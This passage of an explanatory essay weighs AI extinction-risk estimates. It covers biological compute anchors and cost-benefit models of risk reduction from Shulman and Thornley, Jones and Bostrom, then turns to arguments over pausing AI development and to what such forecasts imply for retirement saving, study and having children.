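The largest known AI training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor, and the result was not transformative AI, so matching a human childhood in raw computation was clearly not enough with the methods of the time. The evolution anchor is still a factor of 2 × 10^14 away. If training runs grow fivefold every year, the time needed to reach it is:

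log(2 × 10^14) / log(5) = 14.3 / 0.70 ≈ 20 years

This would put the date in about 2046, but growth could hardly continue at that pace. If the 2025 run cost $500 million and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, computing would be about a thousand times cheaper after 20 years, but the final run would still cost around $10^20, roughly a million times the world's annual economic output. If growth slowed to a doubling every year, reaching 10^41 would take 47 years. More efficient software could shorten this time, because cutting the computation a program needs to a tenth has the same effect as using a computer ten times as large. Cotra's model included cheaper hardware, better software and a limit on spending.

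Producing human-level intelligence through evolution could take more than 10^41 operations, even though that was enough on Earth. As with the anthropic shadow, we can only observe a history in which we came to exist, and Bostrom's 2004 paper considers the possibility that evolution failed to produce intelligence on 99.9% of the planets where life began. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the expected number of operations per success is 10^44. Reaching that number would take only about four more years if available computing power grows fivefold annually, but ten if it doubles annually.

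Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that AI will not use computation in the way that brains or evolution do, so the amount they needed is almost no guide to the amount AI needs. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers reach 20 watts. In his view, AI's arrival depends on how good the algorithms are, and we can't use biology to predict when researchers will discover better ones. He also pointed to earlier failures, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction, based on the brain's computing power, that human-level machines would arrive by about 2010.

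Cotra's forecast has moved in the direction Yudkowsky expected. In 2020 her median was about 2050, and by August 2022 it was about 2040. The biology was the same, but she had revised her views on which abilities AI would need to transform the world and how soon it could help with its own development. The anchors captured the important point that far larger training runs would produce far more capable systems. But the lowest and highest anchors differed by 17 orders of magnitude, and the date depended mostly on judgements about AI that could not be derived from biology.

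## How should the estimates guide public policy and priorities?

Governments must decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes while forecasters disagree about the odds by factors of ten or more. Agencies already deal with a milder form of this problem in road safety and air pollution, where a policy changes each person's risk of death by a tiny amount. Economists have applied the method agencies use for these small risks to catastrophes, and some have used it to ask whether anyone should build very advanced AI at all.

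### What a small reduction in risk is worth

US agencies put a dollar figure on safety using the "value of a statistical life", the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $13 million. Agencies infer it mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million.

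Suppose that a programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. For the roughly 340 million people in the United States, at $13 million per statistical life, this is worth:

340,000,000 × 0.001 × $13,000,000 ≈ $4.4 trillion

That is $13,000 per person. The calculation gives no weight to other countries or to future generations.

The one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk is the original risk multiplied by the share that the programme removes, and the benefit is proportional to both.

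| Risk without the programme | Programme removes 10% of it | Programme removes 1% of it | Programme has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $44 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $0 |
| 1% | $4.4 trillion | $440 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% | $440 billion | $44 billion | $0 |
| 0.01% | $44 billion | $4.4 billion | $0 |

Nobody should take the $44 trillion literally. It comes to $130,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year, and people who would pay $1,300 for a small reduction in risk can't necessarily pay a hundred times as much for a large one. The last column matters more for policy, because research that turns out not to reduce the risk is worth nothing, however high the risk is.

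### A programme for the United States

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to events that kill at least 5 billion people. It uses Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

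In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, which they expect to lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With deliberately cautious inputs (a statistical life worth $7 million, a 7% annual discount rate, and no benefit until the end of the decade), that reduction is worth $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans who are already alive. With inputs they consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

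The cautious figure is about a seventh of the $4.4 trillion above, although both are for a risk reduction of one in a thousand. It is lower because Shulman and Thornley use a lower value per life, discount the future and allow for Americans who survive the catastrophe.

The weakest part of their case is the size of the reduction. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. With the cautious inputs, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so it would fail the test if it achieved only half the reduction they expect.

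About 94% of the itemised costs are for pandemic defences, including new vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, even though AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. A ranking of risks is therefore a poor guide to budgets, which should depend on what the next billion dollars can achieve.

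The same breakdown casts doubt on the 0.5-point reduction. Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics comes to only about 0.3 points per decade, so on that figure even perfect pandemic defences could not reduce the risk by 0.5 points. Either the inexpensive measures on AI and nuclear weapons would have to reduce risk substantially, or the pandemic risk must be higher. Shulman and Thornley think it is higher, because Ord's figure leaves out pandemics that kill billions without permanently destroying humanity's potential.

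### How much of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of around 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so he asks how much a self-interested population should spend to reduce it.

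In his model, people divide their income between consumption and preventing a single possible extinction event about ten years away. His baseline assumes a 1% risk and that spending could remove up to half of it. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a typical American's remaining life at about 180 years of average consumption. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best amount averages above 8% of GDP, but it is zero in some cases, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

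With the other baseline values unchanged, optimal spending in Jones's equation is zero for any ten-year risk below about 0.24%. That threshold lies between the estimates of the two main groups in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. At a constant annual rate, the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 0.39% per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%. Optimal spending is therefore about 5% of GDP under the experts' estimate and zero under the superforecasters'.

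The zero result is less reliable than it looks, because nobody has measured how well spending on safety research works. Jones chose the effectiveness figures himself, and the first few billion dollars of such research could achieve far more per dollar than his formula allows. His results are better evidence that large budgets could be justified than that small ones are wasteful.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

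AI could also make people much richer and healthier, so avoiding it would mean giving up those potential gains. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), models how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for them. An economics journal published the paper in 2024.

In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year makes sense as long as:

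annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and 1% × 6 is 6%. This is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because 1% × 10 is 10%.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. With γ at 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, which takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

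If the annual risk doubles to 2%, the left side starts at 12%, so nobody should use the AI at all, even with γ at 1. Jones writes that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and mortality halves |
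|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because the benefit a person can get from consumption is limited. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because they offset the danger directly. In Jones's model, a death from cancer counts the same as a death in an AI catastrophe. Jones discounts future years by 1% and assumes that AI cuts annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%, so the sum of the two rates falls from 2% to 1.5% and the expected future becomes a third more valuable. A 25% risk of losing that future cancels the gain. Higher consumption accounts for the few extra points in the table.

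Treating all deaths alike is also the model's most debatable assumption. It makes a 10% chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people reject this, and anyone who considers extinction worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

The second version also allows only two choices, using AI now or never using it. If a delay would make AI safer, waiting may be better even when the risk is below the limit. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. The original code missed some cases in which pausing was the best choice, according to a correction in August 2025.

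### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher limits. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

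(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it doubled remaining life to 80 years, the limit would be 50%. That is about twice the limit that a similar doubling gives in Jones's model, because Bostrom's first calculation does not discount later years.

Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk, since waiting may reduce it. During each year of delay, about 2.5% of the people who would otherwise have benefited die. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Early on, a year's wait lowers the risk by about five percentage points, which is well worth the deaths. After about nine years the risk is down to 19%, and another year's wait is no longer worth the deaths because it would lower the risk by less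 than two points. If the risk had started at 5%, waiting would never have been worthwhile.

In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longer if he discounts the future or assumes that people value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. He also expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours fast development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full deployment.

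All these results count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom says they do not imply any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway, and called the calculation almost irrelevant to policy. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view, but that it may form part of a more plausible one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a rush he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

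The models also imply that people who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still want different policies. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because extra consumption would help them more. In Bostrom's, old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy people, who lose less by waiting. A single national figure for acceptable risk doesn't show these conflicts.

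### Does the value of the future change the answer?

Many people who work on existential risk are concerned for a different reason, that extinction would prevent the lives of all future generations. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base their policy on this concern, because it would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject them. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as policies based on this concern would.

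The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the argument from future generations works even in theory. Suppose that each century humanity reaches has value v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of everything afterwards is:

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, so the policy adds:

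(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of one century's value, whether the risk per century, r, is 1% or 1 in 6. When r is higher, the cut removes more risk this century, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would add only one century's worth of value.

Thorstad's result undermines the common inference that a high risk makes prevention enormously valuable for the distant future. It does not affect the calculation for people alive today, because the number of present lives a policy saves still rises with r.

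The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will later be low. If so, the value of the future depends on the later risk, and r no longer cancels out. The table shows what a policy adds if this century's risk is 1 in 6 and the policy cuts it by a tenth.

| Risk after this century | Expected value of later centuries | Value the policy adds |
|---|---|---|
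| Stays at 1 in 6 | 6v | 0.1v |
| Falls to 1% per century | 100v | 1.7v |
| Falls to 0.1% per century | 1,000v | 17v |
| Falls to 0.1% after ten more centuries at 1 in 6 | 166v | 2.8v |

The reply therefore works only if the risk falls a long way, falls soon and stays low for a very long time. If the decline is moderate or late, most of the extra value is lost. One proposed reason to expect a decline, which both Jones and Bostrom mention, is that people spend more on safety as they get richer. Superintelligent AI that shares human values might also protect humanity from other dangers. But new technologies have raised the risk in the past century, and anyone who expects a lasting decline has to explain why later inventions won't do the same.

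### Acting on unreliable numbers

A reader of Hanania's article on AI researchers' estimates argues that the exact probability of extinction hardly matters for policy, since people should try to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude whether it is 2% or 17%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such probabilities too unreliable for policy and prefer measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

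Both positions support many inexpensive measures. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic defences would cost about $30 billion a year. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion. Pandemics that severe have happened about once a century, so the spending would pay for itself if it prevented a fifth of them, whatever the risk of extinction.

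AI safety research is also cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test over a wide range of probabilities. At $13 million per statistical life, $10 billion of research breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 440,000. That is about 1/9,000 of a 2% risk or 1/75,000 of a 17% risk, so the difference between those two estimates is unlikely to change the decision.

Halting frontier AI development is much harder to justify, because it would mean giving up large benefits. The next table applies Jones's limits to the two probabilities, treating a halt as a decision not to use the technology.

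| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Choice at 2% | Choice at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 3, no health benefits | 1.9% | Halt | Halt |
| γ = 2, no health benefits | 4.9% | Continue | Halt |
| γ = 2 or 3, mortality halves | 26.5–29% | Continue | Continue |

The reader's claim holds in the first and last rows but fails in the middle row and for some temporary halts. If safety research removes a fifth of the risk each year, a year's delay lowers a 17% risk by 3.4 points but a 2% risk by only 0.4. In Bostrom's framework, that delay is as bad for people alive today as 2 to 2.5 points of added risk, so it is worthwhile only at the higher probability.

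A rule that allows only measures worth taking at any probability forbids a halt to AI development even when the risk is 50%, because a halt would give up the benefits of AI for nothing if the risk were zero. Governments that follow the rule don't have to name a probability, but when they decide on a halt, the measure that gives up the most, they act as if the risk were low. The rule helps governments choose a first set of policies, but it is a poor guide to whether those policies are enough.

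According to another comment on Hanania's article, it is easy to make the mistake of comparing these limits with the overall risk of extinction. AI powerful enough to cure most diseases is probably also powerful enough to kill everyone, so the large benefits and the extinction risk belong to the same futures. If there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes that capable, an overall risk of 17% means a 34% risk in the futures where it does. That exceeds the 29% limit, so the answer in the last row changes from continuing to halting.

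A third comment suggests that some low forecasts already assume that governments will restrict dangerous AI. If so, low forecasts are also a poor argument against restrictions.

### The arguments over slowing AI

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public clearly supports building it. This demand sets a standard of evidence and does not depend on any particular probability.

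*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a ban could work. Scher and colleagues work at Nate Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but they also base their argument on a much lower risk than he expects. They write that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and that accepting even this risk would be inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

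The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The largest known runs of 2025 used about 500 times the upper limit. Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would let developers build more capable systems within the limits. Existing AI systems would remain available. The halt could last for decades.

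Scher and colleagues' comparison with nuclear safety is a good reason to reject the idea that a 10% risk is too small to act on. It is a weaker argument for a halt, because a power station with stricter safety rules still produces electricity, while a halt would postpone whatever superintelligence might do for medicine. Someone who accepts Jones's assumptions about mortality could agree that the risk is 10% and still want to continue development. Scher and colleagues think racing towards superintelligence is worse than a halt, but they acknowledge a halt's drawbacks: the loss of useful AI, damage to industry and financial markets, the end of America's technological lead, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some risk of authoritarian control.

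Supporters of rapid AI development often argue from competition and give no probability of catastrophe. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that favours actions that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals.

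Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose such a race, that fear of falling behind could start a war, and that both sides might neglect safety and lose control of the AI. They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke China into racing.

Bostrom's paper contains a more detailed case against pausing. Development could move to less careful companies or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, which would make progress afterwards sudden and harder to control. Enforcement could require a powerful surveillance system, and a temporary measure could turn into a permanent ban. If people called for a pause and no disaster followed, the public might ignore later warnings. He adds that even a failed campaign for a pause could have benefits, such as more money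 for safety research.

These objections mostly concern how much a halt would reduce the risk, which matters as much as the risk itself. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the United States continues. If it halts alone, there might be an 80% chance that a less careful developer builds the same system, and a 15% risk of catastrophe if that happens. The total risk is 12%, higher than if the United States had continued. If an international agreement lowers the chance that anyone builds the system to 20%, with the same 15% risk if someone does, the total is 3%.

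Scher and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist. Ord is more hopeful in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because if progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems rather than rely on forecasts. An agreement on AI that improves itself may be harder to reach in time, and a sudden jump in capability would give the leading developer a strong reason to keep going.

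## How should the estimates guide personal decisions?

A 35-year-old who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% risk per decade might wonder whether to keep paying into a pension, finish a degree or have a child. The estimate only helps them judge how likely they are to survive. They also need to know what their savings and skills will be worth if AI transforms the economy without killing anyone, and whether they could do anything to lower the risk.

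Lowering the risk is almost never worthwhile for selfish reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 billion of safety work would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who gave $1,000 towards it would improve their chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth almost nothing to them. Across 8.3 billion people, the same gift would prevent about 0.8 deaths in expectation.

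### The chance of reaching retirement

A 10% risk per decade is 1.05% a year, and if it lasts for three decades, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. For comparison, about 14% of people alive at 35 die before 65 in recent US life tables. The next table combines this mortality figure with four estimates from earlier sections, assuming constant annual rates.

| Estimate | No catastrophe in 30 years | 35-year-old alive at 65 |
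|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 1% by 2100 | 99.6% | 86% |
| XPT experts, 6% by 2100 | 97.7% | 84% |
| Ord, 1 in 6 over a century | 94.7% | 81% |
| Hinton, 10% per decade | 73% | 63% |

Ord's row is slightly too pessimistic, because some of his catastrophes leave survivors. On every estimate except Hinton's, the 35-year-old is more likely to miss retirement through illness or an accident than through a global catastrophe. People already save despite that 14% risk, so an extra 1% or 5% is a weak reason to stop. But Hinton's estimate implies a risk of 1.05% a year, which is about the death rate of Americans around the age of 60 and well above the 0.2% or so that a 35-year-old normally faces.

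### What savings would be worth

The US government sells bonds that pay a fixed return on top of inflation. On 23 November 2026 the 30-year bond yielded 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. At that rate, $1,000 grows to about $2,565 in today's prices. If there is a 27% chance that nobody will be alive to spend it, the expected value is $1,870, the same as earning 2.1% a year without that risk.

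That is still better than savers could get a few years ago. *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026) gives a yield of −0.6% for the end of 2021. At that rate, $1,000 shrinks to $835 over 30 years even if no catastrophe occurs.

Changes in the economy could matter more than the risk of death. If AI replaced human workers and governments did not share the gains, people without savings might have no income. This possibility counts against the argument in *Rational retirement plans*, an online essay, that long-term saving is pointless because superintelligence will either kill the saver or make everyone so well off that extra money hardly matters.

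In the table below, a saved dollar has a value of 1 if there is no risk of catastrophe and the economy stays much as it is. All three cases use the 73% chance of survival. The sizes of the economic effects are invented.

| What happens if there is no catastrophe | Value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|
| The economy stays much as it is | 0.73 |
| 50% chance of abundance, in which an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much | 0.40 |
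| 50% chance that wages collapse, in which an extra dollar is worth three times as much | 1.46 |

Someone who believes the estimates in the last row, and so thinks they have a 27% chance of losing everything, should still save more than a person who has never heard of AI risk.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests multiplying normal retirement saving by the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply about a 50% chance of AGI by 2057, so someone who treats AGI as transformative and plans to retire that year would save half the usual amount. The rule assumes that savings lose all their value once transformative AI arrives, an assumption that would be badly wrong if wages collapsed.

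It also treats saving too much and saving too little as equally bad. Someone who saves a tenth of their income and never gets to use it has still lived on the other 90%, but someone who saves nothing and reaches an ordinary retirement could be poor for twenty years or more.

Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that AI would make saving for retirement irrelevant. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, disagrees, although she is optimistic about AI and has invested accordingly. A TribLive commentary notes that earlier inventions changed life enormously while growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. If AI has a similar effect, retired people will still have to pay for health and home care. People whose jobs are exposed to AI have another reason to save, since they may have fewer working years left than they expect, according to the Center for Retirement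 Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026).

Some people worry more about access to their money. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he was not paying into a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, because he wanted his savings available in a disaster. A reply to *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, another forum post, lists advantages of retirement accounts that have nothing to do with AI. For example, means tests generally ignore them, and creditors who win a lawsuit cannot take money from a 401(k).

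### Interest rates as a forecast

If many investors expected catastrophe or abundance soon, interest rates should be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be rich. Both groups lend less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer a higher return. A standard formula called the Ramsey rule gives the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

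r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. ρ is impatience, which includes the annual chance of extinction. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

Investors who are unsure would demand much less than that. Suppose they see a probability p that money will be worthless when a bond is due in n years, because everyone is either dead or has everything they want. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that these two outcomes affect bond prices in exactly the same way. Starting from a real interest rate of zero, the extra return that lenders need each year is:

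(1 − p)^(−1/n) − 1

| Chance that money is worthless when the bond is due | Extra yield on a 10-year bond | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 26 points | 8 points |

In November 2026 the 10-year bond yielded 2.78% after inflation. Investors who saw a 50% chance of extinction or boundless wealth within ten years would demand a much higher yield. The 30-year yield of 3.19% is harder to interpret. It could reflect a 50% chance of such an outcome within 30 years if the yield would otherwise have been about 0.8%, but nobody knows that baseline. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect an upheaval in the next few years, but they can't show whether investors think there is a 10% risk per decade.

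Basil Halperin describes a similar limit in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks this is evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but that an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect.

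### Why rates have risen, and why they may mislead

Real yields have risen a lot since 2021. On this argument, that would be expected if investors had begun to anticipate transformative AI, but there are more ordinary explanations. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) points to heavy government borrowing and to companies issuing debt to pay for AI. At an auction on 19 November, the 10-year inflation-linked bond sold at a yield of 2.903%, the highest since July 2002. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) links this to an expected rate rise by the Federal Reserve.

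Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested some of these explanations. The natural rate, the real interest rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes over three-day periods around important news. News about government finances accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. They call the overall rise a puzzle.

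The newer version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covers 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means the average release made investors expect slower growth or think extinction and boundless wealth less likely, which would be an odd response to good news about AI progress.

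Other models explain the fall in yields without pessimism about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes one by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate drops to near zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to shareholders, while holders of safe bonds expect to become poorer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also expresses doubt that falling yields mean lower expected growth, and suggests that AI could make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances.

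In an earlier paper by Maresca (2025), by contrast, households that expect transformative AI compete to build up wealth before it arrives, and interest rates rise. Since the models differ on the direction of the effect, a saver should be wary of treating bond yields as a forecast of AI. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if faster growth came with much more uncertainty, or if new products kept people wanting more money.

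The assumption that people save less when they expect shorter lives has better support. The cited evidence includes research in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, saving also tended to be lower where people feared nuclear war more, though this is only a correlation.

### Careers and study

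Some students have already acted on short timelines. Alice Blair, who entered MIT in 2023, left because she feared she might not live to graduate, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, which cites a Forbes interview. She now works for the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to join the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, according to a personal blog post, *No Fate But What We Make*. The post describes a wave of such departures, but two cases do not establish one. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is another individual case.

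Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, gives an economic reason to leave college early. He argues in Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that if AI will automate careers by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year taken from a short career.

In the opposite case, training makes later work more valuable. Suppose that four years of study would make someone's work on AI safety 50% more effective, and that the work stops mattering once transformative AI arrives. The table shows their total contribution, measured in years of untrained work.

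| Transformative AI arrives in | Start work now | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 9 years | 9 | 7.5 |
| 24 years | 24 | 30 |

Studying first is better if AI takes more than 12 years to arrive. Nobody knows the date, so the student should multiply the values in each row by that date's probability and add up the results for each option. If the three dates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the totals are 9.0 for starting now and 8.3 for studying first. If the chances are 10%, 30% and 60%, the totals are 17.4 and 20.3, so studying first is better.

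These totals assume that a year of work has the same influence whenever AI arrives. If AI is three years away, a newcomer may not have time to achieve anything useful. Counting that row as zero lowers the first person's total for starting now from 9.0 to 7.5, which makes studying the better choice despite their short timelines. But work done just before AI arrives could be unusually valuable because few people are doing it. The second person would prefer starting now only if a year's work in the three-year case counted more than ten times as much as in the others.

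A student who can take leave and return later risks much less than one who has to give up their place permanently. Taking a job that teaches useful skills also avoids much of the conflict between learning and acting early.

*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should heavily discount forecasts in such an unpredictable field. This is a good reason to avoid plans that work only if AI arrives in a particular year, but a weaker reason to ignore AI, because a plan that ignores AI also depends on a forecast.

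Fear can also drive people away from work on AI. *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm* reports that some high school students are wary of the field because they have heard it could lead to human extinction and want no part in that. This account is second-hand and gives no numbers, but it shows that high estimates can discourage some of the people who might make AI safer.

Health research provides firmer evidence that expecting a short life affects education. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A student worried about AI has only a disputed forecast rather than a reliable test result like theirs.

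### Having children

At Hinton's rate, a child born today has an 83% chance of reaching 18 without a catastrophe. The chance is 97% at Ord's rate and 99.8% at the superforecasters'. For much of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, so parents have often had children despite worse odds than any of these, though few had much choice.

The estimates can't settle whether it is fair to have a child who may die young, because that is a question about values. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise describes how a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child despite the danger of nuclear war, and he said yes. Wise finds it unintuitive that a life would be unfair to the child because it might be cut short. Others think parents should not create someone who may never grow up.

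Wise also worries about being wrong. Many groups have expected the world to end, and she doesn't want to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future. A couple who decide against having children because of a forecast may not learn that the decision was a mistake until it is too late to reverse it.

The effect on parents matters too. In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a parent of four wrote that they would not decide against children because of AI. Another contributor pointed out that children leave less time for work on AI safety. The discussion also covers people who would find the first few years a burden but look forward to having older children, and who might have only the hard years if a catastrophe came soon. Elsewhere, one parent reported not having a second child because their timelines had shortened so much. These are anecdotes, but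 they show that people with similar fears make opposite choices.

Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well can see the same uncertainty as a reason to have a child, because the child might live a longer and easier life than any earlier generation.

### Giving now or later

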